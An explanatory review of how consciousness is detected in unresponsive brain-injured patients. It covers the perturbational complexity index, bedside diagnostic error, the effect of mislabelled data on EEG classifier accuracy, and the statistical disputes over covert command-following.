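Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the index in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), who later used it in Moscow, describe the calculation in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*:

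1. A coil held against the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates the cortex beneath it. The tester repeats the pulse about every two seconds, typically some 200 times, while 60 electrodes record the EEG.
2. A program averages the responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse tends to cancel, and estimates which currents in the cortex produced the result.
3. For each place on the cortex and each moment from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse, the program writes 1 if the activity differs significantly from activity before the pulse, and 0 if it does not.
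4. It compresses this grid of 1s and 0s with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which counts how many new pieces it needs to build the whole sequence.
5. It divides the count by the number of pieces expected from a random sequence with the same share of 1s.

Repetitive sequences need few pieces. The sequence 0101010101010101 needs only three, because after the first 0 and 1 the rest is a copy. The sequence 0110100110010110 also has eight 1s but needs seven pieces.

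With c as the number of pieces, L as the number of entries in the grid and p as the share of 1s, the index is

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the grid, which is low when nearly all the entries are the same. Without this correction, a weak response could score low simply because the grid contained few 1s. The program sets the index to 0 if H is 0.08 or less, because only about 1 percent of the entries are then 1s, and false alarms in step 3 could produce that many by themselves.

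The tester repeats the procedure at several sites, avoiding damaged tissue, and keeps the highest value. One site may connect poorly to the rest of the brain even in a conscious person, so using the highest value makes the test less likely to miss consciousness. It also gives an unconscious person more chances to score high. If the chance of a high score were 2 percent at each site and the sites were independent, testing four sites would raise it to about 8 percent.

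The perfect score depends on taking this maximum. The developers' laboratories later pooled data from healthy volunteers, and the AUC across single stimulation sessions was 0.995, so some sessions in awake people scored no higher than some in unconscious people.

### The benchmark and its cutoff

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) describes the benchmark, which included 102 healthy volunteers and 48 people with brain injuries who could communicate. Some volunteers took part in more than one condition, so there were 200 measurements in total.

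The researchers labelled people conscious if they were awake and could report their experience immediately, or if they were unresponsive during the recording but described an experience afterwards, as people did after dreaming or ketamine anaesthesia. They labelled people unconscious if they reported no experience on waking from non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements) or from the drugs midazolam, xenon or propofol.

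This design has a clear advantage over training a test on bedside diagnoses of unresponsive patients, which would build the doctors' errors into the test. The benchmark also includes people who were conscious but could not respond, as may be true of some patients.

Casarotto and colleagues used ROC analysis to find the best cutoff, 0.31. Every measurement from a conscious person lay above it and none from an unconscious person did, which gives 100 percent sensitivity, 100 percent specificity and an AUC of 1. But they calculated those figures on the same measurements they had used to choose the cutoff. They then applied the cutoff to new patients, but nobody knew which of those patients were unconscious, so this did not test specificity.

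Earlier research had already reported on 47 of the 150 people in the benchmark. In Casali and colleagues' data, awake healthy volunteers scored between 0.44 and 0.67, and the highest score in an unconscious person was 0.31. Any cutoff in that gap would have separated the healthy groups. Minimally conscious patients, who were not part of the later benchmark, scored as low as 0.32, so including them nearly closes the gap.

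### Zero errors in small groups

A test that makes no errors in a study may still make them in future. If its true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent people is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is close for groups of 30 or more but too high for very small ones.

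| Benchmark group | People | 3/n | Exact limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | about 103 | 3% | 3% |
| Brain-injured and awake | 48 | 6% | 6% |
| – stroke in the cortex | 18 | 17% | 15% |
| – stroke below the cortex | 16 | 19% | 17% |
| – recovered from a minimally conscious state | 9 | 33% | 28% |
| – locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost fully paralysed) | 5 | 60% | 45% |
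| Unresponsive, with an experience reported later | about 12 | 25% | 22% |
| Unresponsive, with no experience reported | about 37 | 8% | 8% |
| – non-REM sleep | about 19 | 16% | 15% |
| – each of the three anaesthetics | about 6 | 50% | 39% |

The sizes marked "about" come from the slightly larger pooled dataset, except for the group of 12, which is what remains of the 200 measurements.

More than 90 percent of the measurements of conscious people came from people who were awake. A doctor would want to use the index on people who are conscious but unresponsive, and the benchmark included only about a dozen of them. Although the index missed none of them, it could still miss more than one in five such people.

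These limits hold even when the cutoff is chosen on the same data, as long as it falls between the two groups. Suppose the researchers had set it at the highest of the 37 unconscious scores. On average, one new unconscious person in 38 would exceed it, and the true false positive rate would still be below the 8 percent limit in 95 percent of such studies. The limits assume that future cases resemble those in the benchmark and that nobody adjusted the calculation itself to separate the groups.

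### Patients with signs of awareness

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to 38 minimally conscious patients. It classified 36 as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 99 percent). None of these patients were in the benchmark, so this is an independent test of the cutoff's sensitivity.

In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues used the same cutoff on 12 minimally conscious patients, and 11 exceeded it. The two people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses, but one of them, Silvia Casarotto, had led the 2016 study, so the replication was not fully independent. With so few patients, the confidence interval for that proportion runs from 62 to nearly 100 percent.

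Because of brain damage and fatigue, the Moscow team could stimulate only one site in half of its 24 patients, and three sites in only two of them. In the 2016 study, about 71 percent of patients had three or more sites. Stimulating fewer sites can lower a patient's maximum score but never raise it, so the Moscow scores may be too low. Whether a patient exceeds the fixed cutoff of 0.31 can therefore depend on how many sites a hospital stimulates.

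### Nine vegetative patients above the cutoff

The 2016 study also included 43 patients in a vegetative state. Stimulation produced no significant response in 13 and a simple response in 21. The other nine scored above the cutoff, in the range of conscious people.

To calculate specificity, researchers need people who are known to be unconscious, and a diagnosis of a vegetative state does not establish that. If all 43 patients were unconscious, the nine high scorers were false positives and specificity was 79 percent (34 out of 43). If the nine were conscious and the others were not, the same scores give a specificity of 100 percent. Some of the 34 low scorers may also have been conscious, in which case the index missed them.

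Simone Sarasso, one of the index's developers, argues in his part of the article by Demertzi and colleagues that the simplest assumption is that the nine patients may have kept a capacity for consciousness, because the index never exceeded the cutoff in an unconscious person in the benchmark. The numbers make one alternative unlikely, namely that these were occasional false positives that the benchmark was too small to reveal. If vegetative patients and the 37 unconscious volunteers had the same chance of a high score, all nine high scores would fall among the patients only about once in 400 times.

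The benchmark included people with brain injuries, but all of them were conscious. It therefore shows that an injury need not push a conscious person's score below the cutoff, but it contains no evidence about the scores of people who are both injured and unconscious. Some injured brains might respond in complex ways without supporting any experience, and the benchmark would not reveal this because all the unconscious people in it had healthy brains.

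The patients' later progress somewhat supports Sarasso's interpretation. Vegetative patients with high scores in the 2016 study were more likely than the others to recover signs of consciousness within six months. Their already being conscious would explain this, but so would less severe damage in patients who were unconscious. In Moscow, 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the cutoff. Sinitsyn and colleagues learned what happened to three of them. One had become minimally conscious after six months, and two had not improved.

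A newer version of the index doesn't require estimating cortical currents, takes less than a second to compute, and separates conscious from unconscious healthy volunteers as well as the original, with an AUC of 0.998. But it puts 13 of the same 43 vegetative patients above its cutoff, the nine who scored high on the original index and four whom the original classed as low. Near-perfect results on healthy volunteers therefore don't settle how to interpret the scores of some individual patients.

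### Experiences that people forget

The benchmark's "unconscious" labels are also uncertain, because someone who reports nothing on waking may have had an experience and forgotten it. Demertzi and colleagues call delayed report a reliable but "very coarse" standard. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can reveal about consciousness, warns that asking patients after they recover misses many episodes of conscious experience under anaesthesia, because these rarely leave an explicit memory.

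The best evidence for this comes from the isolated forearm technique. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to keep the muscle relaxant out of the forearm, as Schuller's team did with its awake volunteers, and asks the patient to squeeze with that hand during the operation. A squeeze suggests connected consciousness, meaning awareness of the outside world, as opposed to a dream. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) reviewed the technique under different anaesthetics and called it the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

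*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) used the technique on 260 adults at six hospitals, just after doctors placed a breathing tube. About 5 percent responded to the command. A later study covered 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), about one in ten responded, and none of the patients remembered the commands, though one clearly recalled the surgery.

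A researcher who had labelled those 338 patients by whether they later remembered the commands would have classed every responder as unconscious. None of the responders, about 34 in all, remembered the commands, so the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than one in ten such patients would.

The proportion of patients who respond depends heavily on the drugs and the timing. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35 percent) responded at some point. The University of Sydney reports that responses were less common when patients received anaesthetic continuously before intubation.

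A patient who responds to command may not have ordinary awareness. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* notes that patients in these studies consistently fail to move the free hand spontaneously to alert anyone, as a frightened, fully aware person presumably would. But they heard an instruction, understood it and acted on it. An ordinary EEG would not reliably have identified them either. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) report in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* that patients can respond while their EEG shows a pattern associated with adequate anaesthesia.

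The forearm studies do not show that any particular label in the benchmark is wrong. The benchmark volunteers were unresponsive, but they were not paralysed or undergoing surgery. They could have moved if they had been aware of their surroundings. The more likely error is that a volunteer dreamed and then forgot the dream. The forearm method cannot count forgotten dreams, because dreams produce no hand squeeze. Midazolam, one of the three drugs, is also well known for blocking memory formation.

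Suppose 4 of the 37 "unconscious" measurements came from people who had been dreaming and forgot it. All four scored below the cutoff, so they would count as misses if labeled correctly. Sensitivity among people who were conscious but unresponsive would drop from 12 out of 12 to 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. The AUC would still be about 0.99 if the four scored like the other 33, because awake people make up most of the conscious group. A few wrong labels could therefore hide a serious weakness in detecting consciousness in unresponsive people, where accuracy matters most.

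The benchmark mostly contrasts conditions that differ in much more than consciousness, such as being awake and being under propofol. Researchers can make the comparison harder by keeping the drug or the stage of sleep the same. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* examines dreaming within propofol sedation. Researchers wake the same volunteers several times and ask what they experienced, so recordings made under the same drug can have different labels. This prevents a measure from scoring well merely by detecting the drug, although it does not solve the problem of forgotten dreams.

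### Measures that need no magnetic pulse

Measuring the index requires a magnetic stimulator and a brain scan to guide it, and in Moscow it takes about three hours per patient. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that work as well using spontaneous EEG, which is recorded without stimulation.

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* compared the index with measures of how much the brain's spontaneous activity reorganises itself over time, in 15 healthy volunteers who had received xenon, propofol or ketamine. The study's labels also came from reports on waking. Nobody recalled an experience after xenon or propofol, while everyone given ketamine reported dreaming. The index separated these states, and the spontaneous-activity measures largely matched its results.

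This agreement is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because the recordings came from an earlier study by the index's developers. The sample is also very small. If five volunteers received each drug, only ten recordings under anaesthesia were labelled "unconscious", and a measure that made no errors on them could still have a false positive rate of 26 percent. The labels also match the drugs exactly, so a measure could succeed just by distinguishing ketamine from the other two. *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* (Nilsen, Arena and Storm, 2024) compared the index with spontaneous measures in rats, where this problem is unavoidable because a rat cannot report whether it was dreaming.

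Measures that agree in healthy volunteers can also disagree in patients. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues studied 40 minimally conscious patients. All 40 had index values in the conscious range, but in some, slow delta waves dominated the spontaneous EEG and the alpha rhythm was much reduced. A test that relied on those rhythms could have classified these patients as unconscious, even though they showed signs of awareness at the bedside.

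## Bedside diagnosis and the EEG classifiers trained on it

The volunteers in the benchmark for the perturbational complexity index could say afterwards what they had experienced. Patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury cannot, so researchers developing EEG tests for them usually take their labels from the bedside examination. Classifiers trained on those labels typically reach an AUC between 0.73 and 0.78. Because some of the labels are wrong, the classifiers could be much better than their scores. Whether they are depends on how often the examination is wrong and whether the EEG is misleading for the same patients.

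### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items in six subscales. The examiner gives simple commands, moves an object across the patient's field of view, presses on a fingernail and does other such tests, and records the most complex response on each subscale. Eleven items count as signs of awareness, and a patient who shows any of them is at least minimally conscious.

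| Subscale | Range | Scores that show awareness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0–4 | 3–4 | Moves on command |
| Visual | 0–5 | 2–5 | Follows an object with the eyes |
| Motor | 0–6 | 3–5 | Moves a hand to the source of pain |
| Speech | 0–3 | 3 | Says an intelligible word |
| Communication | 0–2 | 1 | Answers some questions, but unreliably |
| Arousal | 0–3 | None | |

A patient who uses objects correctly (6 on the motor subscale) or communicates reliably (2 on communication) has emerged from the minimally conscious state.

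Examiners cannot diagnose a patient from the total score alone. A vegetative patient can score up to 9 points from reflexes and open eyes, while a patient who fixes her gaze on an object may score lower and still count as minimally conscious. The examiner must also see a response more than once. For example, a patient counts as following a command only if she makes the right movement in at least three of four trials.

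An examiner needs only one sign of awareness to diagnose minimal consciousness, but must find none to diagnose a vegetative state. As *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* points out, the vegetative diagnosis rests entirely on negative evidence, so most errors should be conscious patients labelled vegetative.

### How often the diagnosis changes

Many doctors diagnose these patients without a structured scale. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, compared such diagnoses with those made using the scale in 103 patients at Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. The doctors, nurses and therapists caring for each patient first agreed on a diagnosis from their daily observations. One of two experienced researchers then examined the patient once with the scale.

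The clinical teams had unanimously diagnosed 44 patients as vegetative, but the researchers found signs of awareness in 18 of them (41 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 28 to 56 percent). In eight of the 18, the only sign was a purposeful eye movement, which is easy to overlook in routine care. The teams had disagreed about 18 other patients, 16 of whom showed signs of awareness on the scale.

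The researchers knew each team's diagnosis before they began, so they may have looked harder for signs of awareness in patients labelled vegetative. Schnakers and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the scale limits false positives by requiring repeated responses. Recovery is unlikely to explain the different diagnoses, because the teams' diagnoses included observations from the previous 24 hours.

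A single examination with the scale also misses many conscious patients. In *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017) examined 123 patients at least six times within ten days and took the highest of the six diagnoses as the reference. Of the 62 patients who appeared vegetative at the first examination, 22 (35 percent) later showed signs of awareness, and 16 of those 22 followed a command.

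The diagnosis differed from the reference in 36 percent of patients after one examination, 17 percent after three and 5 percent after five. These figures include every kind of change, even those between levels of minimal consciousness. Patients were no more responsive on later examinations than on earlier ones, so the changes reflect fluctuation more than recovery.

The 5 percent is probably too low, because the reference was the best of six results, so the error had to reach zero at the sixth examination whatever the patients' true states. Among the 58 patients who had a seventh examination, 10 percent of the diagnoses after five examinations still differed from the final diagnosis.

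Keeping the best result from repeated examinations also gives more chances for a false positive, as does stimulating several sites for the perturbational complexity index. Wannez and colleagues found some evidence against a large effect. Every patient who seemed minimally conscious at the first examination seemed so again at a later one, and diagnoses still changed with repetition among the 100 patients whose best result appeared at least twice.

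A Chinese study, *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), combined the two designs. The researchers used the scale at least five times on patients whom clinicians had already diagnosed by consensus. Among the patients whom the clinicians considered unresponsive, one examination identified 22 as minimally conscious and repeated examinations identified 34.

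### A forest of decision trees

The most thorough test of an EEG classifier for these patients is *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness* (Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues, 2018). It used 327 recordings from 268 patients at hospitals in Paris and Liège. Of these recordings, 148 came from vegetative patients and 179 from minimally conscious ones. Each patient's label was the best result from at least three examinations in Paris or five in Liège.

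They computed 28 measures from each recording. Some describe the strength of the brain's rhythms at different frequencies, and others the unpredictability of the signal or the amount of information that distant regions share. The remaining 11 describe the response to irregularities in a series of sounds, which only the Paris patients heard. They summarized each measure over time and then across electrodes, using both the average and the variability at each step, which gave 112 numbers per recording.

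The classifier is a type of random forest that combines 2,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts recordings through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the alpha rhythm is stronger than a certain value. The trees differ because their tests are chosen partly at random. The average of their results is a score for how likely the patient is to be minimally conscious, and it is more stable than any single tree's result.

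| Trained on | Tested on | Test recordings | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Paris group | Same group, by cross-validation | 142 | 0.75 | |
| First Paris group | Second Paris group | 107 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Both Paris groups | Liège | 78 | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.89 |

The 0.75 is an average over 36 combinations of recording length and number of electrodes. The second and third rows are stronger evidence because the classifier was tested on people who were not in its training data. Those tested in Liège were also at a different hospital and were resting instead of listening to sounds. The Liège interval is wide because only 21 of those recordings came from vegetative patients.

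Much of the information came from the alpha rhythm. Across recording set-ups, the full forest's AUC was about 0.035 higher than that of a classifier that used only alpha power.

### Results from 2026

Manasova, Belloli and colleagues trained similar classifiers on French patients and tested them in Germany and Italy (*Multimodal multicentre investigation of diagnostic and prognostic markers in disorders of consciousness*, 2026). They report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50.

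| Recording | France (cross-validated) | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG during the sound task | 0.69 (290 patients) | 0.62 (42) | 0.75 (17) |
| EEG at rest | 0.66 (120) | 0.49 (50) | 0.64 (25) |

If 0.69 is the best balanced accuracy that any threshold achieves, the limits derived earlier put the AUC between 0.69 and 0.81. This range does not indicate an improvement over the 2018 classifier. The result for resting EEG in Germany shows that a classifier that works at one foreign hospital may not work at another.

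Balanced accuracy rose above 0.83 as Manasova and colleagues combined more kinds of recording, including brain scans by magnetic resonance imaging and positron emission tomography (PET), which measures the brain's use of glucose. However, few patients had five or more kinds of recording.

Small studies can report higher figures, but these are imprecise. *Source-resolved electroencephalogram microstates reveal opposing prefrontal-posterior dynamics and a candidate temporal-to-precuneus pathway* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.81 for the best of several EEG measures in 33 patients, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.95.

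### The effect of wrong labels

If label errors are unrelated to the EEG, a simple formula gives how much they lower an AUC. Let a be the share of patients labelled conscious who are actually unconscious, and b the share labelled unconscious who are actually conscious. Let A be the AUC that correct labels would give.

For a random pair with one patient from each labelled group, there are four possibilities:

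- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The test ranks the pair as labelled with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, so the test ranks it as labelled with probability 1 − A.
- Only the "conscious" label is wrong, with probability a(1 − b). Both patients are unconscious, and the test can only rank them by chance, which counts ½.
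- Only the "unconscious" label is wrong, with probability (1 − a)b. Both patients are conscious, which also counts ½.

Adding these up and subtracting ½ from both sides gives

measured AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

The test's measured advantage over guessing shrinks by the fraction a + b, the sum of the shares of wrong labels in the two groups. If every patient labelled conscious is conscious (a = 0), but 40 percent of those labelled unconscious are also conscious (b = 0.4), a perfect test has a measured AUC of ½ + 0.6 × ½ = 0.80.

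The derivation requires that, within each true state, patients with wrong labels have the same distribution of scores as patients with right ones.

### Why 0.76 is not nearly perfect

The 40 percent error rate should not be used to correct the AUC of the EEG classifiers, because it comes from a different kind of diagnosis. Schnakers and colleagues measured the errors of clinical teams working from general observation, whereas the labels in the EEG studies came from repeated examinations with the scale. Using b = 0.4 in the formula would wrongly make a classifier with an AUC of about 0.76 look excellent, since solving for A gives 0.93 and the remaining gap could be noise. The two kinds of diagnosis are easy to confuse. *Managing disorders of consciousness* (Bai, Lin and Ziemann, 2020), a review of EEG in these patients, gives a misdiagnosis rate of up to 40 percent for behavioural scales themselves,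 which is close to the truth for one examination but not for the best of several.

The counts from Wannez and colleagues give an upper limit on b. After six examinations, 40 patients were still labelled vegetative. After three, 21 diagnoses of all kinds had yet to change, but five of those belonged to patients who had not been labelled vegetative by then and who later emerged from the minimally conscious state. So at most 16 of the 56 patients (40 + 16) labelled vegetative after three examinations were wrongly labelled, or 29 percent. After five examinations, the same calculation gives at most 4 of 44, or 9 percent.

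| Test group | Examinations | Measured AUC | Highest b | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Paris group | At least 3 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Liège | At least 5 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Even with these high values of b, the corrected figures are well below 1. They are rough estimates, because the measured AUCs have wide intervals and many of the Paris patients had more recent injuries than the patients Wannez and colleagues examined.

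The limits on b also leave out conscious patients who showed no sign of awareness in six examinations, such as those whose brain activity is the only evidence that they follow commands. A perfect test would produce the Liège result only if 44 percent of the patients labelled vegetative after at least five examinations were conscious.

There is also direct evidence that the classifier makes mistakes. When Engemann and colleagues ran it on 66 healthy, conscious volunteers, it grouped four of them with the vegetative patients.

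They also tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a growing share of the diagnoses in the training data. The AUC in Liège remained stable with up to 20 percent of the labels reversed. Random errors weaken the pattern a classifier has to learn, but with enough examples it can still learn it. Because they left the test labels unchanged, the experiment measured only the effect of errors in training, not how far errors in the test labels lowered the measured AUC.

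### When the EEG and the examination err together

Wrong labels can also make a test look more accurate than it is when the same factor causes errors in both the examiner's diagnosis and the test result. Arousal is an obvious candidate, because a drowsy patient is less likely to respond to a command and also has a slower EEG.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients are conscious and 100 are not. The examiner detects awareness only in the 60 conscious patients who are alert that day. The EEG test detects only alertness, which some unconscious patients also show.

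| True state and label | EEG looks alert | EEG looks drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, labelled conscious | 60 | 0 |
| Conscious, labelled vegetative | 0 | 40 |
| Unconscious, labelled vegetative | 20 | 80 |

The test is positive in 60 percent of conscious patients and 20 percent of unconscious ones, which gives a true AUC of 0.70. It is positive in all 60 patients labelled conscious and in 20 of the 140 labelled vegetative, which gives a measured AUC of 0.93. If the test's errors had been independent of the labelling errors, the measured AUC would have been 0.64.

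A researcher who knew that 40 of the 140 vegetative labels were wrong, and used the formula to correct for them, would make the estimate worse. The corrected AUC would be 1.10, above the maximum possible value of 1. The researcher could at least infer from this that the errors are not independent. If the correlation were milder, the corrected AUC would be believable but still too high.

In *Classification of Level of Consciousness in a Neurological ICU Using Physiological Data*, Gomez, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to separate vegetative from minimally conscious patients in intensive care using only heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. The AUC was 0.69 in patients with one type of brain haemorrhage, not far below that of the EEG classifiers, and 0.64 in patients with another type.

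Gomez and colleagues took their labels from daily neurological examinations, not from the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. They counted patients who opened their eyes only in response to pain as vegetative, and those who opened them spontaneously or could be roused by a voice as minimally conscious. On the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, patients who open their eyes spontaneously can still be vegetative. The classifier may therefore have detected how awake the patients were, although Gomez and colleagues did not test this explanation. Sedation could have had a similar effect, since staff recorded the EEG before pausing sedation for the examination.

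This problem affects the EEG classifiers less because their labels combine examinations on several days, but some patients are drowsy every day. Engemann and colleagues suggest that alpha power, their most useful single measure, may partly reflect arousal. Conscious patients the examiners missed may also have more severe injuries than those they detected, and an EEG closer to that of a vegetative patient. The true AUC could therefore be above or below the measured 0.73 to 0.78.

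### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

If nobody can supply correct labels, researchers can still learn something about a test's accuracy by making an assumption. Latent-class models treat the true state as unknown and estimate it from the agreement between several imperfect tests. Two yes-or-no tests are not enough, because their four combinations of results give only three independent frequencies, and there are five unknowns: the base rate and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Three tests produce eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

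The solution works because good tests agree with one another. If the errors are independent within each true state, the covariance between the results of tests i and j is

θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ

where θ is the base rate and J is a test's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The three covariances show how the tests compare in accuracy, and the frequency with which all three are positive supplies the rest. The researcher must also assume that the tests are better than guessing, since otherwise the two states could be swapped.

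The model's weak point is its assumption that the tests err independently. If a bedside examination, an EEG classifier and a heart-rate classifier all track arousal, they will often agree, and the model will estimate a high accuracy for all three, even though the hidden state it has recovered is arousal rather than awareness. Adding terms for shared errors gives the model more unknowns than three tests can determine.

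A researcher can bound a classifier's accuracy by assuming only a maximum number of wrong labels and calculating the best and worst accuracy compatible with it. In *The diagnostic and prognostic value of auditory statistical learning ability* (2026), an EEG classifier identified as minimally conscious 19 of the 25 patients with that diagnosis and 7 of the 21 patients diagnosed as vegetative. If all the diagnoses were correct, its sensitivity was 76 percent and its specificity 67 percent.

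Suppose that all 25 minimally conscious patients were conscious, and that up to four of the 21 vegetative patients were too. If there were four, and all were among the seven whom the classifier called minimally conscious, its sensitivity would be 79 percent and its specificity 82 percent. If all four were among the other 14, the figures would be 66 and 59 percent.

These ranges hold however the errors are related, but they widen quickly as the maximum number of wrong labels rises. With up to seven wrong labels, a third of the vegetative group, specificity could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. The method is therefore useful only if the researcher can defend a low maximum. The ranges also do not include the uncertainty from testing so few people.

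A third approach is to wait and see whether a vegetative patient whom a classifier labels conscious later recovers. If so, perhaps the classifier was right. *Neuroprognostication of Consciousness Recovery in a Patient with COVID-19 Related Encephalitis* (Sangare, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a 56-year-old man who scored only 2 of 23 points on the scale 55 days after he fell ill. A related Paris classifier, built on the same 28 measures, gave a 54 percent probability that he was minimally conscious. Doctors began immune treatment on day 66, he could communicate by day 71, and he eventually went home with only mild deficits.

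His recovery does not show that he was conscious on day 55. The treatment may have restored consciousness, and a probability of 54 percent was not a firm prediction. Using outcome as a criterion assumes that patients recover because they were already conscious, not because they were younger, less badly injured or better treated. Researchers must also account for decisions based on the diagnosis, since a patient whose doctors withdraw life support cannot recover.

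*Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months* (2026) followed 227 patients. Six clinical facts, including age, the cause of the injury and whether the patient had received spinal cord stimulation, predicted emergence with an AUC of 0.745. Three measures of the brain's response to sounds had an AUC of 0.654, and adding them to the clinical facts raised the AUC only to 0.772, a difference that chance could explain. Emergence is diagnosed from behaviour, so a conscious patient who remains paralysed may never meet the criteria.

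The recordings that best match the current diagnosis differ from those that best predict recovery. In the French data of Manasova and colleagues, PET had the highest balanced accuracy for diagnosis, 0.73, but only 0.50 for later improvement, though the second figure rests on just nine patients who improved, out of 44 with PET and a known outcome. Accuracy for EEG during the sound task was 0.69 for diagnosis and 0.55 for improvement. For scans of the brain's white matter it was 0.69 and 0.74, probably because these scans show how much tissue has survived. A good test of present awareness could therefore score badly against outcome, and a measure of structural damage could score well without detecting awareness.

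## Looking for awareness in patients who cannot respond

Researchers can avoid relying on bedside diagnoses by giving a patient commands and checking whether the EEG changes with them. Because the researchers chose the commands, they know for certain how to label each EEG recording. If a classifier can use the EEG to distinguish commands to imagine moving a hand from commands to imagine moving the toes, the patient probably heard, understood and obeyed them. A patient who does this without any visible response shows covert command-following, also known as cognitive motor dissociation.

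### From a classifier's accuracy to a positive result

Imagining a movement changes the brain's rhythms between about 7 and 30 cycles a second over the areas that control movement. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues explain in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012) that these rhythms typically weaken on the side of the head opposite the limb and strengthen on the same side as the limb. The researchers ask the patient to imagine the movement many times, train a classifier on some of these trials and test it on the rest.

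The classifier's accuracy or AUC measures how well it performed on one patient's recording, not how well the method detects awareness. An AUC of 0.60 does not mean that the patient has a 60 percent chance of being aware. Researchers test only whether luck could explain the result. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least that good if the EEG had nothing to do with the commands, and many call the patient positive if the p-value is below 0.05.

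The complete procedure, including how many attempts the patient gets, has its own sensitivity and false-call rate, which is how often it gives a positive result when nobody gave a command.

### Three patients out of sixteen

Damian Cruse and colleagues tried the method at the bedside in *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state* (2011). They reported that 3 of 16 vegetative patients (19 percent) could follow commands.

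The researchers recorded the EEG in blocks. At the start of each block, they told the patient to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes whenever a tone sounded, and 15 tones followed. Most patients completed between four and eight blocks of each kind. For each trial, the researchers measured the strength of four frequency bands at 25 electrodes and 300 moments, which gave 30,000 numbers. A support vector machine, which learned a weight for each number, then classified the trial as "hand" or "toe".

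In each fold, the team left out one hand block and the neighbouring toe block, trained the classifier on the other blocks and tested it on those two. This avoids the main fault of the picture experiments, in which training and test data shared blocks. To decide whether a patient's accuracy was better than chance, the team used a binomial test, which treats every trial as an independent coin toss.

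### The reanalysis

Cruse's team shared its data and software with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who reached a different conclusion in 2013. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, they questioned the assumptions that neighbouring blocks have no special relationship and that trials within a block are independent.

They tested the first by also leaving out hand and toe blocks that were far apart. If the classifier detects imagined movement, the distance between the blocks should not affect its accuracy. In one of the three positive patients, accuracy fell to chance as the distance grew, and in another it fell below chance.

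Slow drift can push accuracy below chance. Suppose a patient's muscle tension rises steadily from 1 to 8 over eight alternating blocks, with values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the hand blocks and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the toe blocks. If the researcher leaves out the first hand block and the last toe block, the remaining hand blocks average 5 and the remaining toe blocks average 4. The classifier learns that higher tension means "hand" and misclassifies both left-out blocks. The same effect could hide a weak but real response.

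The trials were not independent either. Patients' EEG contained muscle activity that varied from block to block, so trials within a block resembled one another more than trials from different blocks. When Goldfine and colleagues ran the classifier separately at each moment of the recordings, it did worse than chance much more often than independent guesses would. This would happen if the classifier got whole blocks right or wrong together, but not if a patient disobeyed the commands.

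The reanalysis therefore replaced the binomial test with a permutation test that kept blocks intact. The researchers reassigned the labels "hand" and "toe" to whole blocks, repeated the analysis, and counted how often the relabelled data gave an accuracy at least as high as the real data. They also averaged accuracy over all pairs of blocks. The *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* gives the results for each person, including a healthy volunteer for comparison.

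| Person | Accuracy, neighbouring blocks | Binomial p-value | Accuracy, all pairs of blocks | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 61% | 0.0015 | 56% | 0.093 |
| Patient 12 | 71% | 0.0000003 | 59% | 0.065 |
| Patient 13 | 78% | 0.00000003 | 80% | 0.029 |
| Volunteer 2 | 76% | 0.00000000003 | 75% | 0.002 |

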